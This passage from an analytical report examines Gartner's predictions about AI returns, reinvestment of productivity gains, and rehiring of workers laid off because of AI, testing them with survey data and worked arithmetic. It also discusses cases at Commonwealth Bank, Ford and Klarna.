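Companies often begin with easy projects, so later ones may cost more even if they reuse much of the earlier work. The shared parts also have to last long enough to be reused. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of organizations with high AI maturity kept AI projects running for at least three years. At the others, a system may be shut down before a later project can reuse any of it.

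Running costs also add up. If each of the insurer's systems costs $100,000 a year to operate, ten of them cost $1 million a year, as much as the first project cost to build. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey, about 20% said AI operating costs had constrained their use of AI. Those costs include charges for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

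Sharing also has mixed effects on safety, because a common security check can catch the same weakness in every project, but a flaw in a shared component can expose all of them at once. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 48% of leaders at high-maturity organizations named security threats among their top three barriers to using AI. Data problems were named by 29%, compared with 34% at low-maturity organizations. This small gap doesn't mean that high-maturity organizations' earlier work on data was useless, because they may be attempting harder projects.

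Many companies could not tell whether their costs were falling. KPMG (2026) surveyed 204 leaders of large US organizations, and only 26% said the operating costs of their AI systems were fully visible. Even with good records, a company could overestimate how much its earlier work had saved, because AI tools improve for everyone. If better tools make any new project 10% cheaper and a company's costs fall by 20%, only about half of the reduction comes from its own earlier work. The company could separate the two effects by comparing each project's cost with a current quote for building the same thing from scratch.

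### Gartner's four technologies

In its release, Gartner lists domain-specific generative AI models, vibe coding, AI-powered wearables and embodied AI as technologies that can help with Shift 4, but doesn't say how any of them would make the next project cheaper.

The case is clearest for domain-specific models. Gartner's 2025 list of technology trends defined these as language models trained or adjusted on specialized data for an industry, function or process. Gartner said they cost less and make fewer mistakes on such work than general models. An insurer that adapted a model to its claims could use it again for letters and fraud checks, though probably not for hiring. General models are improving so quickly that the adapted one might fall behind before the insurer had used it for three tasks, but the insurer could still use its test examples to judge a replacement.

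Vibe coding can make even the first project cheap, but it doesn't necessarily make each project cheaper than the last. Crable's summary of the 2025 Hype Cycle describes it as a risky way to create "not-for-production" software, which a company does not put into regular use. It suits experiments, so the insurer could try five versions of a claims screen in a week and have engineers build the best one properly.

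Companies have gone well beyond experiments. Nearly a third of the people Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. EY (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 534 senior US business leaders. Among those whose organizations were investing in AI, 87% had deployed or were piloting programs to build internal software with AI, but 72% said problems with such software were slowing progress. On its survey page, EY warns of teams "duplicating software that no one will maintain", which is the reverse of compound value. If nobody has read a program's code, the next team cannot easily tell whether it is safe to build on, although a better AI model might later be able to check and repair it.

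Wearables such as smart glasses could help by collecting data. A technician's glasses might guide her through a repair and record how she does it, and the company could then use the recordings to train newcomers or build a fault-finding tool. But the company has to buy glasses for each worker, and EU data protection law limits how it can reuse recordings of employees for a new purpose or share personal data between projects.

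Embodied AI controls a physical machine. Gartner's trends list includes a related term, "physical AI", for robots, drones and equipment that sense, decide and act. A company can copy software between warehouse robots at almost no cost, but it still has to buy each robot, and each building has its own layout and hazards. A mistake can also injure someone. Costs would therefore probably fall slowly, and mostly for companies with many similar sites.

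### How many AI projects pay off

Lowering the cost of each AI project matters more if most projects fail. In October 2025, Gartner analyst Harsh Kundulli said only one in five AI initiatives achieves a measurable return on investment and one in 50 "delivers disruptive value". HR Grapevine's *Workslop, value gaps, & 'psychosis'* (2026) described the one in 50 as delivering "transformational value". Gartner's announcement doesn't define disruptive value or give the number of initiatives the figures cover.

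The word "measurable" matters because a project can pay off without anyone measuring it. Gartner's *Accelerate Enterprise AI Value Realization at Scale*, a web page that offers a guide in exchange for contact details, omits the word and says only 20% of initiatives "deliver ROI".

In EY's 2026 survey, 98% of leaders whose organizations were investing in AI reported a positive return. This can be consistent with Gartner's figure because EY asked about companies and Gartner counted projects. If each project has a one-in-five chance of success, independent of the others, a company with 20 projects has a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. Executives could truthfully report a return from some project even if their AI spending as a whole had lost money.

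In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at least something to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. Gartner (2026) reported in October that 44% of chief executives struggled to show financial returns from AI.

Results also depend on what people count as success. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders in IT infrastructure and operations and found that 28% of AI use cases fully succeeded, 20% failed outright, and about half fell in between. Another Gartner (2026) survey, of 1,303 respondents, found that "high performers" reported positive returns on 81% of their initiatives. Gartner defined that group partly by its willingness to cancel projects that were doing badly. If a company starts 20 projects, eight succeed, and it cancels ten of the 12 failures, its success rate rises from 40% to 80% when canceled projects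 are left out. Gartner doesn't say whether it counted them.

If the one-in-50 figure is roughly right, it is a good argument for Shift 4. A company would need 50 projects on average to get one that transformed its business. Those projects would cost $50 million if the company started from scratch each time, but about $23 million if its shared costs fell as in the table's last column. But projects built from the same data and components will tend to resemble one another, so the company might get very good at producing cheap, useful projects without producing one that transforms its business.

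### The 75% prediction

Gartner predicts that by 2027, companies that reinvest AI's productivity gains in the business will have "eclipsed" 75% of those that use the gains mainly to cut costs.

It is hard to say which companies count as cost-cutters, because Gartner's release gives no rule for classifying a company that cuts costs and reinvests the savings. A company might, for example, cut 40 support jobs and spend the $2.4 million it saves on a new AI product. *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (Gibson, 2026) reports an August 2026 Gartner survey of 150 finance executives, 54% of whom planned to fund increases in AI spending partly by cutting staff and costs in sales and administration.

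Even if Gartner chose profit as its measure of "eclipsed", the number of competitors would matter. Suppose a cost-cutting company has four reinvesting rivals that start behind it, and each has a 30% chance of overtaking it for reasons unrelated to AI. If those chances are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one rival will overtake it, so Gartner's prediction would probably come true even if reinvestment had no effect.

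The deadline fits poorly with Gartner's own advice to finance chiefs. According to Gibson, Nauman Abbasi, an analyst in Gartner's finance practice, criticized "rigid 12-month payback demands" and told the executives to take a longer view of returns. A company that began reinvesting after reading the September release would have little time to overtake its rivals, and a worse chance of doing so than one that began in 2024.

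Researchers could test a more precise version of the prediction. Before looking at later results, they would classify companies by what they did with their AI gains in 2025 and 2026, and choose a measure such as operating profit. At the end of 2027, they would calculate the share of cost-cutters that had lost their lead to a reinvesting rival. A share well below 75% would refute the prediction. They should also calculate the share of reinvestors that had lost a lead to a cost-cutter. If that were also about 75%, Gartner's number would be right but wouldn't support its advice.

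Gartner (2026) reported in November that "AI-driven competitive displacement" had entered the top five in its survey of emerging business risks. This ranking shows that companies are worried about rivals with AI, but it isn't evidence that the rivals who reinvest are winning.

### What companies do with the gains

EY (2025) surveyed 500 senior US leaders. Among those whose organizations had gained productivity from AI, only 17% said the gains had led to a smaller workforce. Far more said they had reinvested the gains in existing AI (47%), new AI (42%), cybersecurity (41%), research and development (39%) or training (38%). Many companies did more than one of these, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

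The finance executives in Gartner's survey seem more eager to make cuts, but they were describing plans, and plans for AI have been a poor guide to what happens later. In 2025, 35% of the leaders in EY's surveys expected their organizations to be spending at least $10 million on AI a year later, but only 23% were. McKinsey found a similar gap for jobs. The share of respondents who expected AI to reduce their workforce was about double the share who later reported that it had.

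Many companies may neither turn AI's productivity gains into savings nor reinvest them. Kelly (2026), in *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*, reports Gartner research in which just 3% of organizations had achieved the cost savings they wanted through productivity gains. Gartner's *Stop the Money Burn* says executives are mistaken to expect greater efficiency to lower costs by itself. Companies also have to cut spending or move people to other work. Yet in a Gartner (2025) survey of 114 human resources leaders, only 7% of organizations gave employees guidelines on using the time AI saved. A company that aims for savings could lose to a rival simply because it never achieves them, which complicates the 75% prediction.

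### Do reinvestors do better?

In EY's 2025 survey, 71% of leaders at organizations investing at least $10 million in AI reported significant productivity gains, compared with 52% at those investing less. An EY executive concluded that "the magnitude of investment matters". But $10 million is a small sum for a very large company, and a company whose first projects succeeded has more money and more reason to invest again.

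McKinsey's evidence has a related problem. Tinkoff and colleagues identified "high performers", about 6% of respondents, who credited AI with at least 5% of their organization's earnings and called its effect significant. According to McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*, nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Those shares imply that about 16% of the organizations that redesigned workflows were high performers, compared with about 2% of those that did not. The difference is large, but most organizations that redesigned workflows still had not reached that level. Because McKinsey chose the group by its results, the survey also cannot show whether the redesign produced the earnings or was funded by them.

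Successful companies could also pursue savings and growth together. McKinsey's high performers pursued growth or innovation alongside efficiency. In Gartner's study of teams that use AI, 81% of the most productive teams reported higher cost savings for the company, by an average of 27%, and 71% reported creating more novel products. Gartner's *Autonomous Business and AI Layoffs May Create Budget Room* (2026), which covers the survey of 350 executives, found similar rates of job cuts at companies with high and low returns, so it gives no evidence that job cuts alone lower returns.

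All these firms sell advice on AI. EY benefits if clients believe that spending more brings larger gains, and Gartner can use a low success rate to sell its help. The executives who answer their surveys are also judging projects that many of them approved. The firms do publish awkward results, such as EY's finding that AI spending had fallen short of plans, so we need not assume they invent the good ones. But a respondent's opinion is weaker evidence than a company's accounts. The survey by Baslandze and colleagues, which compared executives' perceptions with their companies' figures, is better support for reinvestment, though the gains it found from innovation and higher demand were modest.

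A large company with, say, 40 similar branches using the same AI could get a more reliable answer by choosing 20 at random to spend their savings on training and new services while the rest return the money to head office. Past success would not determine which branches could reinvest, so a difference in profits two years later would be much easier to interpret.

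## What the rehiring prediction says and how it relates to the four shifts

In its September release, Gartner predicted that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of "employees laid off due to replacement by AI", often at a significantly higher cost. Gartner is warning that some of the savings from job cuts won't last, so companies won't be able to keep reinvesting them. The release doesn't specify who would be rehired, what counts as needing to rehire, or which layoffs are included in the total. Gartner published other versions of the prediction in February, June and October, and they don't all mean the same thing.

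### Rehiring people and refilling jobs

Rehiring normally means bringing back the same person, while refilling means hiring anyone to do the work the company cut. Gartner uses "rehired" in September, but the higher training costs it expects fit refilling better, since a former employee should need less training than someone new to the company.

Journalists read the sentence both ways. Dhruvaraj wrote that companies could end up rehiring 30% "of those employees", while Hale mentioned the cost to the workers' "future employers", who might be different companies. Rehiring the same people seems to be fairly rare. Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire* cites data from the analytics firm Visier in which employers rehired 5.3% of the people they had let go.

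"Will need to be" also differs from "will be". Suppose the company that cut 40 support jobs finds in 2029 that it needs 12 people back. It rehires five of its former employees and hires four new people, but can't fill the other three jobs because applicants want too much money. The company needed to replace 30% of the people it laid off, refilled 22.5% of the jobs, and rehired 12.5% of the people. Gartner's September prediction is exactly right about this company if it refers to the people needed, but more than twice the actual figure if it refers to the former employees rehired.

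A need for staff is also harder to observe than a hire. Researchers can count hires in payroll records, but the manager of an overworked team and the finance chief may disagree about whether the team needs anyone. Researchers could use job advertisements as a rough measure of need, though a company may not advertise if it expects to find nobody at the salary it offers.

### Gartner's versions in 2026

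In January, Gartner told heads of human resources that some chief executives had cut staff in the hope of returns from AI that had not arrived "and may never", and that some organizations would need to rehire for those roles. Gartner's four later versions of this warning all add a percentage and a date.

| Version | What Gartner counts | Strength of the claim | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February** | Companies that attributed staff cuts to AI | 50% "will rehire" for similar work by 2027 | AI has limits, and customers expect more |
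| **June** | Employees displaced by AI | "Up to 30%" are "expected to be rehired" by 2029 | Rehiring is one of the hidden costs of layoffs |
| **September** | Employees laid off because AI replaced them | 30% "will need to be rehired" by 2029 | Layoffs erode knowledge and the supply of future talent, while labor is scarce |
| **October** | Employees terminated and replaced by AI | 30% "will be rehired" by 2029, with a condition in the headline | Companies decide on layoffs before they understand the work |

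The February version of the prediction came from Gartner's customer service analysts and is clearly about refilling jobs that were cut. Gartner (2026) said the companies would hire people for "similar functions, but under different job titles". This hiring would be easy to miss, because a company that laid off "support agents" might later advertise for "customer advisers". Gartner's headline covers only companies that cut customer service staff, but its opening sentence covers any company that attributed job cuts to AI.

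Emily Potosky, one of the analysts, said AI was not mature enough to fully replace human agents' expertise, empathy and judgment. Her colleague Kathy Ross added that most recent cuts had more to do with the economy than with automation alone. If so, a company that blamed AI for cuts it made because sales were falling might hire again when sales recovered. It would then count toward Gartner's 50% even if AI had never done any of the work.

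February's 50% is a share of companies and September's 30% is a share of people, so the first is not a higher estimate of the same thing. Suppose ten companies each lay off 100 people, and five of them later hire ten people each. Half of the companies have rehired, but they have refilled only 5% of the jobs. To reach 30%, those five would have to hire 60 people each. The Tom's Guide headline *Half of AI job cuts will be reversed by 2027* therefore claims much more than Gartner did. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* correctly refers to a share of companies, but it says they will rehire the same staff, whereas Gartner predicted that they would refill the jobs.

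The June version is the weakest of the four. "Up to 30%" sets a ceiling, so it would be true if employers rehired 2%. In the same answer, Gartner said that "many of these roles may need to be rehired", treating roles and people as interchangeable. It also said that AI's productivity gains were leading to cuts "particularly in early career roles". Those cuts fit poorly with one of the reasons Gartner gave in September, the loss of institutional knowledge, because beginners usually have the least of it. They fit the other reason well, because a company that lays off its beginners will later be short of experienced staff. But those beginners may have built careers elsewhere by then, so the company would probably have to hire other people.

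In October, Gartner changed its prediction from a need to rehire to a statement that employers "will" rehire 30%, and dropped "significantly" from its description of the higher cost. Caitlyn McDonough, an analyst in its human resources practice, said many organizations make decisions about AI and their workforce "in the wrong order", choosing how many people to let go before they know what the work will require.

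The support team that shrank from 100 people to 60 shows how that could happen. If the number of queries grows by 30% over the next three years, the company will need 78 people and have to hire 18. If it had forecast the work first, it could have cut only 22 jobs and hired nobody. Under Gartner's new planning framework, a company identifies the capabilities its strategy depends on, forecasts the work, estimates how much people and AI can each do, compares ways of closing any gap, and only then decides which to fund.

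The headline of Gartner's October release predicts rehiring "if Organizations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning", but the opening sentence omits that condition. The difference matters if a fair number of companies plan well. If 19% of companies planned well enough never to rehire anyone and the rest rehired 30% of the people they replaced, the overall rehiring rate would be about 24%, assuming both groups laid off people at the same rate.

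The 19% comes from a July 2026 Gartner survey of 297 chief human resources officers (CHROs), reported in the October release. It is the share of organizations whose workforce planning helped leaders understand how work was changing, account for AI, and align their talent strategy with business goals. Those organizations were 1.4 times more likely to exceed their revenue goals and 1.5 times more likely to exceed their cost goals. The survey suggests that the headline's condition holds at most companies, but Gartner published nothing from it about rehiring. Only about 56 organizations had this kind of planning, and good management could explain both their planning and their results.

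The June, September and October versions share a percentage and a year, so they probably come from one forecast that Gartner's teams worded differently for different clients. Within four months, though, "up to 30%" became a flat 30% and "expected" became "will". Gartner published no new evidence about rehiring to justify the stronger wording. The September version belongs to the four shifts, and reading the October wording into it would overstate the prediction.

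Press reports blurred these differences further. Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, used both "will need to be rehired" and "will be rehired" for the same forecast. Cawley's (2026) headline for *A costly mistake*, like Gibson's, rounded 30% up to "a third", which adds about 33 people for every 1,000 laid off. The first sentence of Human Resources Director's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* omitted the percentage, so the forecast seemed to cover everyone laid off because of AI. The next sentence gave the 30%.

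### Which layoffs count

Turning the 30% into a number of people requires deciding whom AI has replaced, and Gartner's totals differ widely depending on the definition. In January it said that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 happened because AI had made employees more productive. CFO Brew's *AI layoffs more about repositioning than replacement* reports that Gartner studied nearly 1.4 million jobs and found that 21% of layoffs in that period were related to AI in some way. Most of those were the cuts to older lines of business that Suda described, which Gartner calls repositioning.

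A third figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks the reasons US employers give for announced job cuts. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) shows that employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.7% of the 1,170,821 they announced. The table applies each share to 100,000 layoffs.

| Which 2025 layoffs count | Share of layoffs | Per 100,000 layoffs | 30% of those |
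|---|---|---|---|
| AI made employees more productive (Gartner, first half) | 1% | 1,000 | 300 |
| The employer cited AI (Challenger, January to November) | 4.7% | 4,700 | 1,400 |
| Related to AI in any way (Gartner, first half) | 21% | 21,000 | 6,300 |

The comparison is rough because the samples and periods differ. But the largest result is 21 times the smallest, so the choice of definition matters far more than whether the true percentage is 30% or a third.

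The narrowest definition seems closest to Gartner's phrase "replacement by AI", but it would leave out the people employers are most likely to need again. If AI does a support worker's job, the company has little reason to want the worker back. Employers are more likely to rehire workers if they cut the jobs expecting AI to do the work and then found that it couldn't. Strictly speaking, AI never replaced those workers. Gartner's explanations in January and October are about such premature cuts, so the prediction makes most sense if it includes those workers.

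The widest definition has the opposite problem, because it includes cuts where AI has not taken over the work. A company that closes an old product line to pay for AI engineers, for example, may never want to do the old work again. Such repositioning fell from 17% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to 7% in the second, according to CFO Brew, while all AI-related layoffs fell from 21% to 13%. Other AI-related layoffs, which should include any direct replacement, therefore rose from about 4% to 6% of all layoffs.

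In an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer service and support leaders, only 20% had cut agents because of AI. Most said their headcount had stayed steady while they served more customers. The 20% is a share of leaders, about 64 of them, and Gartner did not publish how many agents they cut. The figure can serve as a base for the February prediction, which counts companies, but not for the September one. It also doesn't conflict with the 1%, since a fifth of service departments could each cut a few jobs without much effect on total layoffs.

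None of these definitions covers people companies never hired. CFO Brew reports that some employers paused hiring because they expected AI to raise productivity. If these employers later need the staff, they will have to recruit in the same tight labor market, but nobody will have been laid off or rehired.

### What employers say, and 30% of it

Challenger's count is the most convenient base because it comes out monthly and gives a number of jobs. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, and 214,218 since 2023. International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for the year, about 21% of all announced cuts.

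Both outlets took their numbers from Challenger, so their agreement shows only that they copied them correctly. Challenger's older figures offer a better check. The firm had counted 71,683 cuts attributed to AI by the end of November 2025. Its total for 2025 alone was 54,694 at that point and 54,836 by the end of the year, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), so December added 142. Adding 71,683, 142 and 142,393 gives 214,218.

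If Gartner's 30% applied to these totals, employers would need to rehire about 42,700 of the people in the 2026 count, or about 64,300 of those counted since 2023. If employers kept citing AI for layoffs at the average monthly rate for 2026 until the end of 2028, the total would reach about 538,000, and 30% of it would be about 161,000. However, employers would have little time before the deadline to realize they needed the people laid off late in 2028, unless "by 2029" means by the end of that year.

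These figures only illustrate scale and are not forecasts, because Challenger counts announced job cuts, not actual departures. Some announced cuts never happen, and others come years later. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and has named AI among the reasons. Some of those employees could still be working there when Gartner's deadline passes. The count also covers only the United States, while Gartner's argument is about labor forces worldwide.

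A few large announcements can change the total considerably. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, according to CME Group (2026). They cited it for 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. May and November together make up 42% of the eleven-month total, so researchers testing the prediction would need to follow what happened at a fairly small number of companies.

Employers' stated reasons for layoffs may not be the real ones. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the claim that AI is replacing workers en masse does not match the labor data. Potosky similarly told HR Dive that most layoffs in 2025 had nothing to do with AI adoption. She pointed to cuts in the federal government and to companies that had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022.

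Companies may have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, since a plan to automate probably sounds better to investors than falling sales. But an employer worried about its reputation might keep quiet about it, so the count could also miss some cases. Journalists can get the reason wrong too. When Amazon announced thousands of corporate job cuts in October 2025, news reports were quick to attribute them to AI's productivity gains, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Gartner's analysts judged in *AI-Driven, Talent-Focused* (2025) that Amazon was more likely moving money to higher priorities.

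Other trackers don't solve the problem. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* counts technology layoffs that the company or the press attributed to AI, including cuts made to fund AI investment or to respond to disruption in the market. Only some of these layoffs involve AI taking over anyone's work. A useful test of Gartner's prediction would need a list of layoffs that records the tasks each person did, what the employer expected AI to do, and who was doing those tasks in 2029.

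### A warning that comes before the shifts

The prediction is separate from the four shifts. Gartner uses it to warn companies that treat AI mainly as a way to cut staff, then offers the shifts as a better course. Gartner does not explain how the warning supports each shift, but its reasons for the warning suggest the links.

The link to Shift 1 is clearest in the February release. If AI lacks the judgment to handle difficult customers alone, companies will need people to work with it, and those that laid off too many will have to hire again. Both the rehiring prediction and the case for a human partner are weaker if AI can do the whole job.

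Shift 2 offers an alternative to laying people off and hiring later. If support workers can learn to investigate complaints or test AI systems, a company can move them to that work when routine queries disappear. It can also cover unexpected gaps with existing staff. But if jobs change as quickly as Gartner says, a company may need different skills in 2029 from those of the people it laid off in 2026. The argument for Shift 2 therefore supports refilling positions, perhaps under new job titles, more than rehiring the same people.

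Shift 3, by contrast, suggests rehiring the same people. If a company lays off the clerk who knew which supplier sent too few pumps, a new clerk won't know it, however good her accounting skills. The company needs the former clerk back, or at least an hour of her time. Of Gartner's two reasons for the prediction, the loss of knowledge is therefore a reason to bring back the same people, while the loss of future talent is a reason to find new ones. A company that had recorded the reasons for the clerk's decisions and trained her successor would have less need to do either.

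Rehiring is linked to Shift 4 because it reduces the savings from layoffs. Suppose the company that saves $2.4 million a year by laying off 40 support workers later has to hire 12 people at $72,000 each, a fifth more than it used to pay. This would cost $864,000 a year and leave about $1.5 million of the savings. If the company had already committed the full $2.4 million to other uses, it would be $864,000 short. Spending part of the savings on training might have reduced the number of people it needed to hire.

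The company in this example still saves most of what it hoped to, and the 12 people would have to cost $200,000 each before the savings disappeared. Severance, recruitment fees and lost customers would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. But even if the prediction is exactly right, many of the layoffs could still have made money. Paulman is right that cost-cutting was a mistake only if companies also gave up something more valuable than the wages they saved.

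### If the prediction turns out to be wrong

The shifts could be good advice even if the rehiring prediction fails, because it might fail as a result of companies taking that advice. If they forecast their work properly, move people instead of laying them off and write down what their experts know, they will have fewer people to rehire. A low rehiring figure in 2029 would then count in favor of the shifts. Gartner's October headline allows for this, but Gartner could also use it to excuse a low figure that has some other cause.

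The prediction might instead fail because AI becomes good enough to do the work without the people. That would weaken the case for Shift 1 most, since a company would have less reason to pay for a human partner who no longer improved the results. Some of the training in Shift 2 would also become a poor investment, although the remaining employees would still have to adapt to new work. Shift 3 would matter less wherever a company could safely leave both the work and the checking to AI, but it would still matter where people remained legally responsible for the result, as AccComp's accountants did.

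Shift 3 does not depend on layoffs. AccComp laid off no one, but its accountants forgot how to do their work and the firm got into trouble. Shift 4 does not depend on layoffs either. An insurer that reuses its data connections and security tests saves money on its next project whether it employs 100 people or 60, and those savings might be easier to achieve if AI needed less human help.

A smaller error in the prediction would change even less. If employers needed to rehire 10% of the people they had replaced, a company would still benefit from identifying those people before laying them off. A wrong prediction would most weaken the Gartner release's opening argument against cutting staff, because companies that made deep cuts and never needed the people back would have kept their savings and could spend them on training and new products, as Shift 4 recommends.

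## Whether the laid-off workers will be needed again

Gartner's rehiring prediction depends on four claims:

1. Layoffs cost a company knowledge, along with people who would have grown into more senior jobs.
2. AI will not make up for that loss by 2029.
3. Workers will be scarce.
4. Companies will therefore need to hire again, often at a significantly higher cost.

The September release does not include the claim about AI, but the prediction depends on it, because a company has no reason to hire people for work its AI can do.

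### What companies find they are missing

The staffing firm Robert Half asked US hiring managers why they had restored jobs cut because of AI. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that 40% said the jobs required institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace. Managers also cited managing relationships (39%), increased business demand (39%), and a greater need for oversight and quality control than they had expected (38%).

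These answers give Gartner some support, but they don't show that the company had lost the knowledge its AI lacked. Colleagues who stayed may have had all of that knowledge but no time to do the extra work. Growing demand is a separate reason to hire, since a company with more customers may need more people even if its AI works exactly as planned.

Robert Half also surveyed 1,365 Canadian hiring managers, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Of those who had restored jobs, 37% said their teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools, and 33% said the remaining staff were burned out or had heavier workloads. Either problem can lead an employer to hire even if the layoffs caused no loss of knowledge.

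Companies can also misjudge how much work AI leaves for people. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality* (2026) argues that companies automated the large, routine share of a job but overlooked the few difficult cases that carried most of the legal, financial and reputational risk.

Difficult cases also take longer. IBM's human resources agent answers 94% of employees' queries, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026). Suppose a similar department receives 1,000 queries. The 940 that AI can answer used to take employees five minutes each, and the other 60 take 50 minutes each. The AI saves about 78 hours of work, but 50 hours remain, or 39% of the original total. If the department had 100 employees and cut 94 of them, the remaining six would have enough work for about 39, so the department would soon need about 33 back.

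The loss of future talent will probably have less effect by 2029, because a graduate whom a company laid off or never hired in 2026 would have had only about three years' experience by then. The worst shortages of senior staff should come later. AI is only one possible cause of the decline in entry-level hiring. Besides interest rates, SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points to remote work, which can slow learning on the job, making young workers less valuable to employers. If these explanations are right, companies that never laid anyone off because of AI may face the same shortage.

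### Three companies that changed course

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The bank reversed its decision in August. It told Human Resources Director that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It let the employees choose whether to keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

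The bank reversed its decision within weeks, so it had little time to lose these employees' knowledge. An employee who kept their job would count as neither a rehire nor a new hire. The case shows how a company can misjudge its workload, but not what it costs to replace people who have left.

Ford's reversal was larger. In June 2026 the carmaker said its automated quality systems had performed worse than expected. Over the previous three years it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers to find possible failures before parts reached the factory, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Illingworth notes that in the same week, Ford came first among mainstream brands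 in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality, for the first time in 16 years.

Only some of the 350 engineers that many accounts say Ford "rehired" were former employees, and Ford promoted others from within. It is unclear how many of the former employees had lost their jobs because of AI. Illingworth says Ford let the veterans go, while the Associated Press report by Bussewitz (2026), *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts…*, says only that Ford hired or promoted them. Ford still uses AI for quality control and says it contributed to the improvement.

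The Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs. But Klarna told Hong that it had begun directly hiring only a "small number" of highly skilled people, and that customers needed human agents for "complex, sensitive cases".

Klarna's workforce remained much smaller even after the company admitted a mistake in customer service and resumed hiring agents. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that Klarna had about 2,900 employees, down from about 5,500 in 2022, and that technology had taken over the work of many who left. Most of the decline came from not replacing people who left on their own, so few of those who left would count as laid-off workers in Gartner's prediction.

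Such cases are poor evidence of how often companies reverse their cuts. Journalists have no reversal to report when a company lays people off and never needs them again. Other companies may rehire without announcing it, as Lucy Beaumont of the talent assessment firm SHL told Bussewitz. Estimating the rate requires surveys or employment records.

### How many jobs come back

News reports often cite a Robert Half survey of about 2,000 US hiring managers, but they differ on what its main figure means. TechSpot reported that about 29% of the surveyed companies had rehired people for jobs they had eliminated. The rates were higher in finance (44%) and human resources (35%).

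Robert Half has described the result in two ways. *The AI hiring paradox* says that three in ten employers eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back, while *Navigating the AI era* says that three in ten of those who eliminated positions later added them back. If 400 of 2,000 managers had cut jobs, the second description would mean that 120 restored them, but the first would mean 600, which is more than had made any cuts.

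The narrower version is much more believable. If three in ten employers had cut jobs and then restored them, at least three in ten must have made cuts. But only 14% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said AI had reduced employment at their organizations, according to *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

*Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?*, an August 2026 Robert Half release on ResponseSource, reports that among hiring managers who had eliminated a role primarily because of AI, 32% in the United States and 34% in Canada later hired for the same or a similar position. These figures are the share of managers who refilled a role, not the share of jobs refilled, so their similarity to Gartner's 30% of employees is a coincidence. About two-thirds of the managers had not hired again when Robert Half asked them, although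 some may do so later.

Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found the same percentage. HRTech Edge reports that 32% of organizations that cut jobs expecting savings from AI later rehired staff. But this figure is again a share of organizations, and "rehired staff" could mean former employees or new ones.

A survey by the workforce development firm Careerminds comes closer to what Gartner predicted, because it measured how many of the cut jobs employers refilled. In February 2026, Careerminds polled 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that among organizations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for 25% to 50% of the jobs they cut, and 35.6% had rehired for more than half.

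Those ranges put the average share of jobs refilled between about 26% and 60%. It would be 26% if every organization with a range was at the bottom of it and the others restored nothing, and 60% if every organization was at the top. So Gartner's 30% prediction may already have come true at these organizations seven months before Gartner published it. But the average counts a company that restored one of two jobs the same as one that restored 500 of 1,000, so it could differ greatly from the share of all laid-off workers whose jobs were refilled.

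SHL's survey produced the most striking and least believable result. It covered 2,036 employed adults, split about evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom, in June and July 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), 19% of the American and 13% of the British respondents said that AI had replaced them or that they had lost their job because of it, and that the same employer had later asked them back.

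About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% would be roughly 30 million people. Employers had announced only 214,218 AI-attributed job cuts in the United States since 2023. Even if that count misses most cases, it seems unlikely to be more than a hundred times too low. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or answered carelessly. The headline of Hong's article says that nearly 20% of workers replaced by AI "are being asked back", but SHL's percentage refers to everyone in the sample. SHL also asked about invitations to return, not completed rehires.

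Employment records show a much lower rate of rehiring the same people. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that Visier found a rehiring rate of 5.3% in records covering 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. According to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, the data ran from 2018 to 2024 and counted people who returned within 15 months. Visier's rate therefore comes mostly from layoffs that had nothing to do with AI. The rate had risen recently, but it would have to rise more than fivefold to reach 30%.

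| Evidence | Who or what it covers | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, 2026 | US managers who cut a role mainly because of AI | 32% later hired for the same or a similar role | Refilling |
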